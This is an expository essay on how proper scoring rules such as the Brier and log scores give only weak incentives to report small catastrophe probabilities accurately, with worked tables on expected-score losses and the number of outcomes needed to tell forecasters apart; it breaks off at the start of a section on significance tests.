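# Weak scoring-rule incentives for reporting small probabilities of catastrophe

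## Scoring rules, small probabilities and the incentive to report them

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a reward from a probability forecast and what then happened. Suppose a company wants to know the chance that one of its plans ends in disaster. It hires an adviser, either a person or an AI system, who comes to believe that the chance is 1 in 1,000. The company cannot inspect that belief. The adviser might prefer to say 1 in 10,000, because the company hopes for good news, or 1 in 100, because people seldom blame an adviser for too much caution. So the company asks the adviser to state a probability before the plan runs, then uses a scoring rule to set the payment based on that probability and whether the disaster occurred.

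Many payment formulas can make 1 in 1,000 the most profitable probability to report, but only by a tiny margin over nearby numbers. That small margin causes much of the trouble with scoring small risks.

### How a score makes honesty pay

The most obvious rule pays the adviser in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened, so a report of q earns q if the disaster occurs and 1 − q if it does not. This gives the adviser an incentive to round every small risk down to zero. An adviser who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 earns an average of 0.998002 by reporting it honestly and 0.999 by reporting zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on reasoning under uncertainty, applies the rule to a meteorologist, who does best to report 0% if they think rain less likely than not and 100% if they think it more likely than not. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026)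 use the same rule, written as a penalty equal to the absolute gap between report and outcome, as their example of what to avoid.

"On average" here refers to the expected score, which is the sum of the scores in each outcome, each multiplied by the probability the forecaster gives that outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if, for any belief p the forecaster may hold, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, q = p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

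The difference between a proper and a strictly proper scoring rule matters for small risks. Imagine a rule that gives forecasters 1 point for being on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise, with a report of exactly 50% counted as a forecast that the event will happen. The rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 expects 0.999 points for saying so, and also expects 0.999 for saying 1 in 10 or 49%. The honest report has a higher expected score than any report of 50% or more, but the same expected score as every other report below 50%.

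Two strictly proper rules turn up again and again. One is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Write x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not; the Brier score is then −(q − x)², minus the squared gap between report and outcome. The other is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both have a maximum of zero, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and both fall as the forecast gets worse. (The literature is untidy about signs. Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his version ran from 0 to 2 with low scores best, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent authors also treat scores as penalties.)

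An ordinary case shows the rules at work. A forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance and considers reporting 50% instead.

| Rule and report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, report 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Brier, report 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Log, report 30% | −1.204 | −0.357 | −0.611 |
| Log, report 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

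Under both rules, the honest report has the higher expected score because the forecaster thinks the event is more than twice as likely not to happen as to happen. If it does happen, a report of 50% scores better.

This result does not depend on the choice of 30% and 50%. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected Brier score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², and its slope in q is 2(p − q). The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest at q = p. For the log score, the slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

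All of this assumes a forecaster who cares about the average payment, not its spread. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how the guarantee fails without that assumption. In their example, an analyst earns 100[1 − (q − x)²], a Brier score converted to money, and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. The honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 for certain. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75, and so move the report towards 50%. If the same pattern holds for small probabilities, a risk-averse adviser with a belief of 1 in 1,000 would tend to overstate the danger.

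Some forecasting sites have used scoring rules that were not even proper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves this of the rule then used by Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two sites that collect probability forecasts from many people. Such flaws can matter in practice, since the same paper lists the probability of nuclear war among the numbers that forecasting competitions have helped to inform.

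### What properness leaves open

Anyone who pays by score usually wants more than an honest report. The company also wants its adviser to work at forming a good estimate and, if it plans to keep the adviser, wants the scores to provide feedback that improves the next estimate. Gneiting and Raftery write that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters "to make careful assessments and to be honest", but the definition of a strictly proper rule covers only honesty.

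A proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting, but it may pay too little to make research worthwhile. Suppose an analyst paid by Liu and Saona's formula starts at 50% and could commission a study that will move her to 30% or 70%, with equal chances. If she skips the study, she reports 50% and earns 75. If she commissions it, she expects to earn 79 before the cost of the study, whichever way it comes out. The study is therefore worth 4 to her. If it costs 5, she will skip it and honestly report 50%, and the client will learn nothing.

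*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) makes this point in general terms. Any proper rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs truthfully, but the gain from forming a better belief may be too small to justify the effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) treat rewarding effort as a separate design goal. They look for the proper rule that gives the largest reward for refining a rough belief, and find that standard rules, including the quadratic rule, can fall very far short of it. They also have to cap the payments, because otherwise a client with enough money could strengthen the incentive under any rule by multiplying every score.

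Waghmare and Ziegel call two scoring rules equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other, possibly plus a term that depends only on the outcome. This is the right convention for the mathematics of honesty, because a Brier score paid in cents has the same best report as one paid in millions of dollars. But the size of the payment matters to an adviser deciding whether to spend a month on the question.

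The 4 in the analyst's example is necessarily 100 times the 0.04 that separates the two Brier rows in the table. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* interprets that gap in several ways. It is the expected loss in score for a forecaster who believes 30% but reports 50%, the average loss for one who sincerely believes 50% when the true chance is 30%, and the expected gain in score from information that moves a forecaster from 50% to 30%. The incentive to be honest, the penalty for being wrong and the reward for finding out are therefore the same quantity. Strict properness guarantees that this quantity is above zero but sets no minimum size. If it is tiny for some pair of probabilities, all three incentives are tiny, so focusing on effort instead of honesty won't help the client.

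Feedback also requires outcomes, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, had plenty of them. He worried about forecasters "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. His remedy combined the scoring formula with practice. He thought a little experience with the score would convince a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones that he was fooling nobody but himself.

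Rain forecasters gain experience quickly. In Brier's first example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his penalty scale, against 0.42 for someone who said 30% every time. From a longer series of 85 forecasts, he could compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies and conclude that the forecaster should adjust his probability scale. If 85 forecasts each gave a disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance, most likely no disaster would occur in the series.

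Designers of statistical models also use scores, adjusting a model's parameters until its average score on past cases is as good as they can make it. With the log score, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, this is the classical method of maximum likelihood. They also point to recent work that trains large language models with the log, quadratic and spherical scores (the last is another strictly proper rule). Incentives to report honestly or to research a question play no part in training, but training still depends on the size of the score differences and on having cases in which the event occurred.

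Both people and models have few such cases for the gravest risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments, where scores decide who did best, are a poor fit for existential risk. The stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

### Why a factor of ten matters

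One could object that this weak incentive matters little. Probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 differ by 0.09 percentage points, and if a scoring rule gives them nearly the same score, perhaps the difference between them is unimportant.

That is right for many purposes but wrong for a catastrophe. Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion and a $3 million safeguard would prevent it. At 1 in 1,000 the expected loss is $10 million, and the company should buy the safeguard. At 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is $1 million, and it shouldn't. If the adviser correctly believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000, the company saves $3 million and takes on an expected loss of $10 million. Gneiting and Raftery, following the statistician Mark Schervish, describe such yes-or-no decisions by a cost-loss ratio, which reflects how costly the two possible mistakes are relative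 to each other. Here the ratio is 3 in 10,000, and the company should buy the safeguard if the probability is higher than that. When the possible loss is enormous and the precaution is cheap, this threshold is very low, so an adviser's errors about small probabilities can change what people do.

The absolute error of a forecast is the difference between the reported probability and the right one, in percentage points, and the relative error is their ratio. Reporting 50.09% when the right probability is 50% gives the same absolute error as reporting 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 1,000, but a negligible relative error. The expected harm from a disaster is its probability times its size, so reporting a probability that is ten times too low makes the estimate of expected harm ten times too low.

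Proper scoring rules differ in which errors they penalize more. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000, one adviser says 1 in a million and another says 3 in 1,000. The first adviser is off by about 0.1 percentage points and the second by 0.2, so the first gets the better Brier score on average. In relative terms, however, the first is off by a factor of a thousand and the second by a factor of three, and the second gets the better log score on average. Both rules are strictly proper, so an adviser who said exactly 1 in 1,000 would get the best average score under either. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences in how rules rank imperfect forecasters persist even with infinite data, so whoever picks the rule has to decide which errors matter.

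Another reply is that nobody should estimate these probabilities, and that we should guard against any risk that could ruin everything, whatever its probability. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) discusses a similar dispute between the superforecasting programme, which tries to cultivate skill at estimating probabilities, and Taleb and colleagues, who would rather raise the alarm about systemic risks, even if many of the alarms are false. The paper argues that it is unclear how anyone could justify such a lopsided trade-off without tacitly judging how probable the rare events are. It adds that it is also unclear how much superforecasting methods can improve those judgments.

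The first of these points seems hard to dispute. A company can't guard against every disaster that someone can describe, and if it takes a 1-in-1,000 risk seriously and ignores a 1-in-a-billion one, it is using probabilities, whether or not it writes them down. The second is an empirical question that is hard to settle for two reasons. The expected score is almost flat near the honest report, so an adviser who believes 1 in 1,000 but says 1 in 10,000 worsens their expected Brier score by less than a millionth of a point. Disasters at such odds also happen rarely, so good and bad judges of them can get nearly the same scores for a very long time.

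## Mathematical analysis: what an error in a small probability costs

A client can't fully fix this weak incentive by choosing a different formula, because every smooth proper rule has some of the same flatness. The reason is easiest to see on a graph.

### A straight line under a curve

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 30% scores −0.49 if the event happens and −0.09 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score of that report is p × (−0.49) + (1 − p) × (−0.09). Plotted against p, this is a straight line that falls from −0.09 at p = 0 to −0.49 at p = 1. Every other report has its own straight line.

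On a graph of all these lines, the forecaster's best choice at a given belief p is whichever line is highest there. Under a proper rule, the line for the honest report, q = p, is always highest there or tied for highest, so the honest forecaster's expected score, written G(p), follows the top edge of the set of lines. The top edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards, so G is a convex curve. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from technical conditions, every proper rule comes from a convex curve in this way, and every convex curve gives a proper rule.

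The line for a report q touches the curve at p = q and lies on or below it everywhere else. The expected cost of an error is the gap between the two at the forecaster's actual belief:

cost = G(p) − [G(q) + (p − q) × G′(q)]

Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q, and the expression in brackets is the height of the line. For a forecaster who believes 50% but reports 30%, the curve is at −0.25 and the line is at −0.29, so the error lowers the expected score by 0.04.

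At the point where a line touches a smooth curve, the two have the same height and the same slope. Close to that point, only the bend of the curve separates them. If w(p) is the curvature of G at p (its second derivative), then for small errors

cost ≈ ½ × w(p) × (q − p)²

The loss in expected score has no linear term in q − p, so an error half as large causes a quarter of the loss, and an error a tenth as large causes a hundredth of it. This property is called the flat maximum.

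Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, used the same picture to argue that the maxima of proper scoring rules are "inevitably quite flat". They were psychologists worried that the payments in perception experiments gave subjects little reason to respond carefully. They wrote that the flatness of proper rules was already well known, and credited Murphy and Winkler's 1970 work. Their own point was that flat maxima appear far beyond probability forecasts. Choosing from a long list of closely spaced options, each best for some belief, amounts to reporting a probability, and the same lines and curve show how much expected payoff a poor choice loses.

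Under the quadratic rule, an error of one percentage point lowers the forecaster's expected score by the same amount at 50% as at 2%. This is because the loss depends on how sharply the rule's curve bends, and the quadratic rule's curve bends equally everywhere. Their remark that a forecaster loses least near the curve's lowest point, which is at 50% for this rule, is therefore incorrect. Small probabilities are a problem because even a tenfold error in them is tiny in absolute terms.

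Using a rule whose curve is not smooth does not help much either. The rule that pays 1 point for being on the right side of 50% has a curve made of two straight pieces that meet at 50%, so errors that do not cross 50% do not lower the expected score.

### The exact costs at 1 in 1,000

For the Brier score, the honest forecaster's expected score is G(p) = −p(1 − p), and the line for a report q is −q² − p + 2pq. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

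Brier cost = (q − p)²

which is exact for errors of any size, since the curvature is always 2.

For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the line for a report q is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The gap is

log cost = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), or about 1,001 when p is 0.001.

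The table gives the cost of several reports for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.001.

| Report q | Error | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules the event out | 0.000001 | Infinite |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 times too low | 0.000000998 | 0.0059 |
| 0.0001 | 10 times too low | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.0005 | 2 times too low | 0.00000025 | 0.00019 |
| 0.001 | None | 0 | 0 |
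| 0.002 | 2 times too high | 0.000001 | 0.00031 |
| 0.01 | 10 times too high | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 can lose at most a millionth of a point by understating it, because the report cannot go below zero. Reporting zero loses exactly as much as reporting 2 in 1,000. A forecaster who believes 50% and reports 5%, also a tenfold understatement, loses 0.2025, which is 250,000 times the loss from the tenfold understatement in the table.

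The expected loss is much larger under the log rule. Zhang and Ding point out in their course notes, *Scoring Rules*, that the log rule is more sensitive at small probabilities, and a derivation in the notes helps explain why. Suppose a report q earns f(q) if the event happens and f(1 − q) if it does not. For honesty to be best at every belief p, the slope of f must satisfy p × f′(p) = (1 − p) × f′(1 − p). One solution is f′(p) = 1 − p, which makes both sides equal to p(1 − p) and gives the quadratic rule. Another is f′(p) = 1/p, which makes both sides equal to 1 and gives the log rule. When p is 0.001, the first slope is 0.999 and the second is 1,000. So if someone reports 0.001 and the disaster happens, a slightly higher report would have improved the log score about a thousand times as much as this version of the quadratic score.

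A point means something different under each rule, so the two columns of the table are not directly comparable. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) suggests rescaling the rules so that the score for perfect knowledge is the same under each, as is the score for complete ignorance. Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a forecast that was certain and right, and nothing for a forecast of 50%. On that scale, reporting 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 costs the adviser about a third of a cent under the Brier score and $2.02 under the log score. The log score's incentive for honesty is about 600 times stronger here, but it is still only about 0.2% of the $1,000 payment.

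As an event becomes rarer, the penalty for understating its probability shrinks much faster under the Brier score than under the log score. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty for a tenfold understatement is 0.81p² under the Brier score and about 1.4p under the log score. At 1 in a million, the Brier penalty is a million times smaller than at 1 in 1,000, while the log penalty is only a thousand times smaller. For a disaster of fixed size, the amount by which the error understates the expected loss is also proportional to p, so the log penalty stays proportional to that amount while the Brier penalty shrinks relative to it.

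The approximate formula, half of w(p) times the squared error, is inaccurate for errors this large. For a report of 0.0011, it gives a loss in expected log score of 0.0000050, close to the exact 0.0000047. For a report of 0.0001 it gives 0.0004, less than a third of the true loss, and for 0.01 it gives 0.04, about six times the true loss. The log rule's curvature changes rapidly near zero, so its value at 0.001 is a poor approximation of its value at 0.0001 or 0.01.

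### Why saying too little costs less than saying too much

Under both rules in the table, a report ten times too low costs less than one ten times too high. This is awkward for anyone worried about catastrophes, since the adviser who shades a risk downwards gets the lighter penalty. An exact formula that works for large errors shows where the difference comes from:

cost = ∫ |p − t| × w(t) dt, for t between q and p

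The variable t can stand for a decision threshold. Suppose an adviser has many clients, each of whom buys a safeguard if the reported probability is above the client's own cost-loss ratio t. Reporting q instead of p changes the decision only for clients whose thresholds are between q and p. Those clients make the wrong choice, at an expected cost of |p − t| times the damage at stake. For the company with the $3 million safeguard, t is 0.0003, so hearing 0.0001 when the right figure is 0.001 leaves it worse off by 0.0007 × $10 billion, or $7 million, on average.

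The formula adds up such mistakes over all thresholds, and the weight function w(t) sets how much each threshold counts, an interpretation Gneiting and Raftery also take from Schervish. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, as though clients were as likely to act at 70% as at 0.07%. Only 0.09% of that range lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, so a mistake that costs the company $7 million barely changes the Brier score.

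An understatement can only affect thresholds between zero and p, while an overstatement can affect any threshold above p. The tenfold understatement covers a range 0.0009 wide, and the tenfold overstatement one 0.009 wide. The mistakes within the wider range are also larger on average, so under the Brier score the overstatement lowers the expected score 100 times as much. In general, a report k times too high lowers the expected Brier score k² times as much as one k times too low. The log rule gives more weight to low thresholds, so under it the overstatement lowers the expected score only about 4.8 times as much.

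Under the log rule, the infinite penalty for reporting zero stops a sensible forecaster from saying zero about anything they think possible, but it does little to prevent smaller understatements. When p is small, a report k times too low reduces the expected log score by roughly p × (ln k − 1 + 1/k), which grows very slowly with k. Each further factor of ten adds at most p × ln 10 to the loss, or 0.0023 when p is 0.001. At that p, an adviser who reports 1 in a million loses less in expectation than one who reports 1 in 100. The report has to fall to about 1 in 2.3 million before the two losses are equal.

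Comparing the two possible outcomes explains why the incentive is so weak despite the infinite penalty. If the disaster happens, the adviser who said 1 in 10,000 scores −9.21 and the honest adviser scores −6.91, a difference of 2.30. If it does not happen, the understated report scores better by 0.0009. The disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the first difference adds 0.0023 to the expected loss from understating. The second offsets 0.0009 of that, leaving 0.0014. Under the Brier score, the two reports score almost the same even if the disaster happens, with −0.9998 for the understated report and −0.9980 for the honest one.

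In another sense, the log rule does punish understatement more. Suppose one adviser believes 1 in 1,000 and reports 1 in 100, while another believes 1 in 100 and reports 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, both lose the same amount. Bickel attributes to Savage a proof that, for yes-or-no events, the quadratic rule is the only one with this symmetry. Under the log score, the adviser who overstates the risk loses 0.0067, and the one who understates it loses 0.0141. But from either belief, an adviser still loses less by reporting a number ten times too low than one ten times too high.

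### How much a careless chooser loses

Winterfeldt and Edwards also measured flatness in a simpler task. A subject sees two lights and says which is brighter, earning 1 cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The subject says "first" if their probability that the first light is brighter is above a cutoff. The best cutoff is ½. They assumed that over many trials every probability from 0 to 1 comes up equally often, and calculated that a subject with cutoff c would earn an average of ½ + c − c² cents per trial.

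A cutoff of ½ earns 0.75 cents. A cutoff of ¼ or ¾ earns 0.6875 cents, a loss of 8.3%, which they give as 8%. Any cutoff between ¼ and ¾ loses less. A subject who picks a new cutoff at random between 0 and 1 on every trial still earns two-thirds of a cent, a loss of only 11%.

The loss is small because a wrong cutoff usually doesn't change the subject's answer. With a cutoff of ¼, the answer changes only when the probability is between ¼ and ½, which happens on a quarter of the trials. On those trials the two answers are fairly close in value, and the wrong one costs ¼ cent on average. The average loss over all trials is therefore ¼ × ¼ = 0.0625 cents.

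Winterfeldt and Edwards found this partly reassuring, because if even bad decisions usually do little harm, that may help explain how the world keeps working despite them. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) similarly argues that when competing statistical models predict people's judgments about equally well, the user can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

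Both arguments assume that whoever makes the error also bears the loss. That is true of a subject who loses a fraction of a cent or a user choosing between models, but not of an adviser who costs the company $7 million by understating a risk.

### Raising the stakes

If a millionth of a point is too little, the client could make each point worth more. Winterfeldt and Edwards called larger payoffs the most obvious and most successful way to strengthen an experiment's incentives, and they suggested almost nothing else for probability estimates. They were still pessimistic, and knew of no experiment that had tried larger payoffs for such estimates.

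Suppose the client pays $1,000 × [1 − (q − x)²], where q is the probability the adviser reports and x is the outcome (1 if the catastrophe happens, 0 if it doesn't). An adviser who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 expects to earn $999.00 by reporting it, and gives up less than a tenth of a cent on average by reporting 1 in 10,000 instead. If the client multiplies the payments by a thousand, the adviser expects $999,001 for an honest report and gives up 81 cents by understating the risk. The expected loss is a thousand times larger, but it is still about 0.00008% of expected earnings. Scaling up the payments leaves this percentage unchanged in any payment scheme, because the loss and the expected earnings grow by the same factor.

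Winterfeldt and Edwards call the share "relative expected loss", or REL, but consider the money more important because "no one pays off in RELs". That seems right whenever the adviser weighs the score against something with its own price. If a study costs $5,000, or a gloomy report puts a $50,000 contract at risk, the adviser will want to know how many dollars accuracy is worth, and larger payments do help.

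The share lost also depends on what counts as earnings. In the lights experiment, a subject who never looks and always says "first" earns half a cent, so only the remaining quarter of a cent depends on skill. A cutoff of ¼ loses 25% of that quarter of a cent, compared with 8.3% of total earnings. The change is more extreme for the adviser. Reporting zero loses 0.000001 and reporting 1 in 10,000 loses 0.00000081. The tenfold understatement therefore loses 81% of what the adviser could gain by reporting honestly instead of reporting zero, though that whole gain is only 0.000001.

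The share is the better guide where larger payments cannot help. On a leaderboard, as Bickel notes, multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves everyone in the same order. A client with a fixed budget of $1,000 cannot multiply the payments, and needs to know how much of the money depends on the adviser's accuracy. Multiplying the scores also enlarges the part that is due to luck, so it does not help show which of two advisers is better.

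Strengthening the incentive soon becomes difficult, even for a wealthy client. For the tenfold understatement to cost the adviser $1,000 on average, the client must set the payments at about $1.23 billion per Brier point or $713,000 per log point. The client can subtract a fixed amount from every payment without changing the incentive, so nobody has to pay a billion dollars each time no disaster occurs. If the adviser then pays the score as a penalty, the amounts are as follows:

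| Rule and report | Adviser owes if there is no disaster | Adviser owes if there is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, 1 in 1,000 | $1,235 | $1,232 million |
| Brier, 1 in 10,000 | $12 | $1,234 million |
| Log, 1 in 1,000 | $713 | $4.92 million |
| Log, 1 in 10,000 | $71 | $6.56 million |

An honest adviser would need a fee of about $1.2 million to break even on average under the Brier score, and about $5,600 under the log score. The log score is more practical, but an honest adviser would still owe almost $5 million under it if the disaster happened, even if their estimate of the risk was perfect.

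Most people would not consider that a fair bet just because it breaks even on average. Bickel finds that in many situations risk aversion changes the best report only slightly, and that it usually affects the log rule least. But the effect can be large. In a calculation by Murphy and Winkler that Bickel cites, a risk-averse forecaster who believes the probability is 90% does best under the quadratic rule by reporting about 64%.

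Winterfeldt and Edwards suggested a way to keep large stakes manageable in laboratory experiments, one of which had used payoffs of up to $10 for a single response. They advised experimenters to "cheat" by arranging for most subjects to win too little, then adding some very easy trials at the end to bring their earnings up to the intended level. This method would not help a client worried about a real disaster, who cannot add easy trials afterwards.

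The client also can't collect money that the adviser doesn't have. Suppose the adviser goes bankrupt after losing $1 million. Under either rule in the table, a disaster then costs the adviser the same $1 million whether the report was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or zero. The report affects only what the adviser owes if there is no disaster, which is least for a report of zero. Raising the stakes this far therefore gives the adviser a reason to say that the disaster cannot happen.

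## Mathematical analysis: how many outcomes it takes to tell forecasters apart

A client has to judge its advisers by the scores they actually received, because it cannot observe their expected scores. When the risks are around 1 in 1,000, most questions resolve without a disaster, and on those questions the adviser who gave the lowest probability of disaster scores best.

### When nothing happens, the lowest forecast wins

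Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, each about a different, independent disaster with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster correctly says 0.001 every time, and the other, the understater, always says 0.0001. The chance that none of the 100 disasters happens is 0.999^100, or about 90%. With 1,000 questions, it is still 37%. Whenever no disaster happens, the understater scores better on every question, and a forecaster who said zero would score better than both.

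Any other strictly proper rule would give the same ranking. On the earlier graph of expected scores, the line for a report of 0.0001 is above the line for a report of 0.001 at a probability of 0.0001, and below it at a probability of 0.001. Two straight lines cross only once, so these cross between those two probabilities, and the line for the lower report is higher from the crossing down to zero. The height of a line at zero is the score when the event does not happen, so the lower report always scores higher over a run in which the event never happens.

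This is not really a defect in the rules, because a run without a disaster is evidence of a low risk. A run of 1,000 questions without a disaster has a 90% chance if the risk is 0.0001 and a 37% chance if it is 0.001, so it favours the lower number by about 2.5 to 1. The understater's total lead under the log score is 0.90, the natural logarithm of that ratio (2.46 before rounding). This is weak evidence, but a leaderboard shows only who is ahead, not how strong the evidence is.

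A prize for first place turns this into an incentive to understate. Suppose an adviser thinks each event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and their only rival reports 1 in 1,000. The adviser can win about 90% of contests with 100 questions by reporting slightly less. The rival can then go lower, and the two can keep undercutting each other until they reach zero. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pressure on a single question. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 50%, and knows that rivals have said 10% and 90%, cannot come first by saying 50%.

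### Scoring as counting disasters

The point where the two lines cross also determines which forecaster is ahead when disasters do happen. If a forecaster gives the same report on every question, their average score is the height of that report's line at the observed frequency, which is the share of questions on which the disaster happened. The understater is ahead if this frequency is below the crossing point, and the accurate forecaster is ahead if it is above. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) reach the same result algebraically in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, showing that this frequency is the only feature of the outcomes that affects the difference in scores between two constant forecasts.

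The cut-off is 0.00055 under the Brier score, halfway between the two reports, and about 0.00039 under the log score. Any other strictly proper rule also has a cut-off between 0.0001 and 0.001. Reweighting a rule can therefore move the cut-off within that range, but it doesn't change how often disasters occur.

The table shows how often the understater comes out ahead when the true chance is 0.001.

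| Questions | Disasters expected | Chance of no disaster | Understater ahead (Brier) | Understater ahead (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 14% | 41% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 12% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 7% | 1% |

With up to 1,000 questions, the choice of rule makes no difference, because a single disaster gives a frequency of at least 0.001, which is above both cut-offs. With 2,000 questions, a single disaster gives a frequency of 0.0005, which is above the log cut-off but below the Brier cut-off. The Brier score is therefore slightly more likely to put the wrong forecaster ahead with 2,000 questions than with 1,000.

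A reader commenting on *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, works out a similar case for common events. Each event has a 45% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 45% and the other always says 55%, so the worse forecaster wins if more than half of the events happen. The chance of this is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

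### The number of questions needed

How many questions does it take before the accurate forecaster is reliably ahead? Write D₀ for the accurate forecaster's lead on a question without a disaster and D₁ for the lead on a question with one. D₀ is negative and D₁ is positive. If p is the true probability, then for each question

mean lead = D₀ + p(D₁ − D₀)

variance of the lead = p(1 − p)(D₁ − D₀)²

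Over n independent questions, the mean of the total lead grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) grows only in proportion to the square root of n. The mean total lead reaches two standard deviations when n is four times the variance of the lead on a single question, divided by the square of the mean lead on a single question.

| | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
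| Lead if no disaster happens (D₀) | −0.00000099 | −0.00090 |
| Lead if a disaster happens (D₁) | 0.00180 | 2.303 |
| Mean lead per question | 0.00000081 | 0.00140 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.0000569 | 0.0728 |
| Questions needed for two standard deviations | 19,700 | 10,800 |

The accurate forecaster's mean lead per question is the expected score loss from a tenfold understatement, calculated in the previous section. On a single question, the standard deviation of the lead is about 70 times the mean under the Brier score and 52 times under the log score. If a set has enough questions for the expected total lead to equal two standard deviations, the accurate forecaster will be ahead in roughly 98% of such sets. A client who wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level needs about twice as many questions.

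If a forecaster reports a tenth of a small true probability p, the client needs about 20/p questions to detect the error with the Brier score and 11/p with the log score. When p is 1 in a million, that is about 20 million questions or 11 million. However rare the disasters are, the client needs to see about 20 of them with the Brier score or 11 with the log score. Smaller errors take more disasters to detect. If the forecaster reports half the true probability, the client needs about 64 with the Brier score and 52 with the log score.

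Serafini and colleagues published the calculation closest to this one. Each of their questions is whether an earthquake occurs in a given square on a map. They set the true probability at 0.001 because, in the days before the L'Aquila earthquake, forecasters had estimated a comparable chance of a shock above magnitude 5.5 nearby. They compared a correct forecast with one a third as large over 10,000 squares, and declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the expected score difference excluded zero. The comparison was inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the log score. Nearly all the other comparisons favored the correct forecast. By the two-standard-deviation measure, this comparison needs about 36,000 squares for Brier and 26,000 for log, so 10,000 was unlikely to be enough.

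They ran the same test on the parimutuel gambling score, an improper rule that earthquake-forecasting experiments have used. When the comparison included a reference forecast of 0.005, the test picked the wrong forecast 33% of the time and almost never picked the right one. More squares would not fix this, because the rule gives the wrong forecast a better score on average.

Other published figures are lower, but they are for more common events. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino conclude in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that for infrequent events it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish that a forecaster has skill. Their figure can't apply to events with a probability of 1 in 1,000, because about three-quarters of sets of 300 questions would contain no event. The simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* drew its true probabilities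 evenly from 0 to 1, so few events were rare. Even so, 100 questions were enough to reveal a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

A commenter there asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions can't reveal it. It may not for everyday questions, but the tenfold understatement costs the company $7 million on average, and 100 questions would almost never reveal it.

General theorems about forecasting contests require far more questions. According to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), the number of questions needed to guarantee picking a forecaster within ε of the best grows like log(n)/ε², where n is the number of forecasters. Separating the two forecasters here would require ε below 0.00000081, which makes 1/ε² more than 1.5 trillion. That guarantee has to hold for even the hardest possible questions. For this pair, 20,000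 questions are enough because the Brier score varies very little from one question to the next when disasters are rare.

### When a significance test makes things worse

When there are few disasters, a client who distrusts the leaderboard and runs a standard significance test instead can be misled even more.

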